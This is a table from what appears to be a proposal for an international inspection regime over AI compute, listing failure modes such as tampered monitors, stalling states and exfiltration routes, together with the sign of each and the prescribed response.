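### Failures, signs and responses

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A patch adds surveillance | The published difference includes a new input or transmission, or the record gets longer | The laboratories refuse the emergency route; the states vote on the function as a new kind of device |
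| A state objects only to delay | It objects on the last day, names no test that fails, or repeats an objection that the panel has rejected | The panel rejects objections without a test; human inspectors work at that state's expense until the monitor is in place |
| Somebody has copied a monitor's keys | Two different records have the same number, or the host's copy differs from the inspectorate's | Revoke the unit; treat its records since the last physical check as unproven |
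| Somebody has broken a signature method | A state signs the inspectorate's chosen message without the private key | Rely on the other method; install a third during site visits |
| Data leave by another route | The operator's switch counters exceed the monitor's totals, or inspectors find an unlisted cable | Trace all cables in the hall; re-run declared work from that period |
| All units share a flaw | One laboratory demonstrates it on a test unit | Suspend the type; send inspectors; use the emergency route |
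| A laboratory conceals flaws | It misses planted flaws that its rivals find | Repeat its tests elsewhere; replace it if this happens again |
| The inspectorate treats ordinary changes as emergencies | Later reviews find that the flaws were minor | Require the host's consent for further emergency patches until the states have reviewed the practice |
| The limit no longer prevents training | Researchers show that useful updates fit through the slow cable | Lower the limit through a revised specification; add power sensors until it takes effect |
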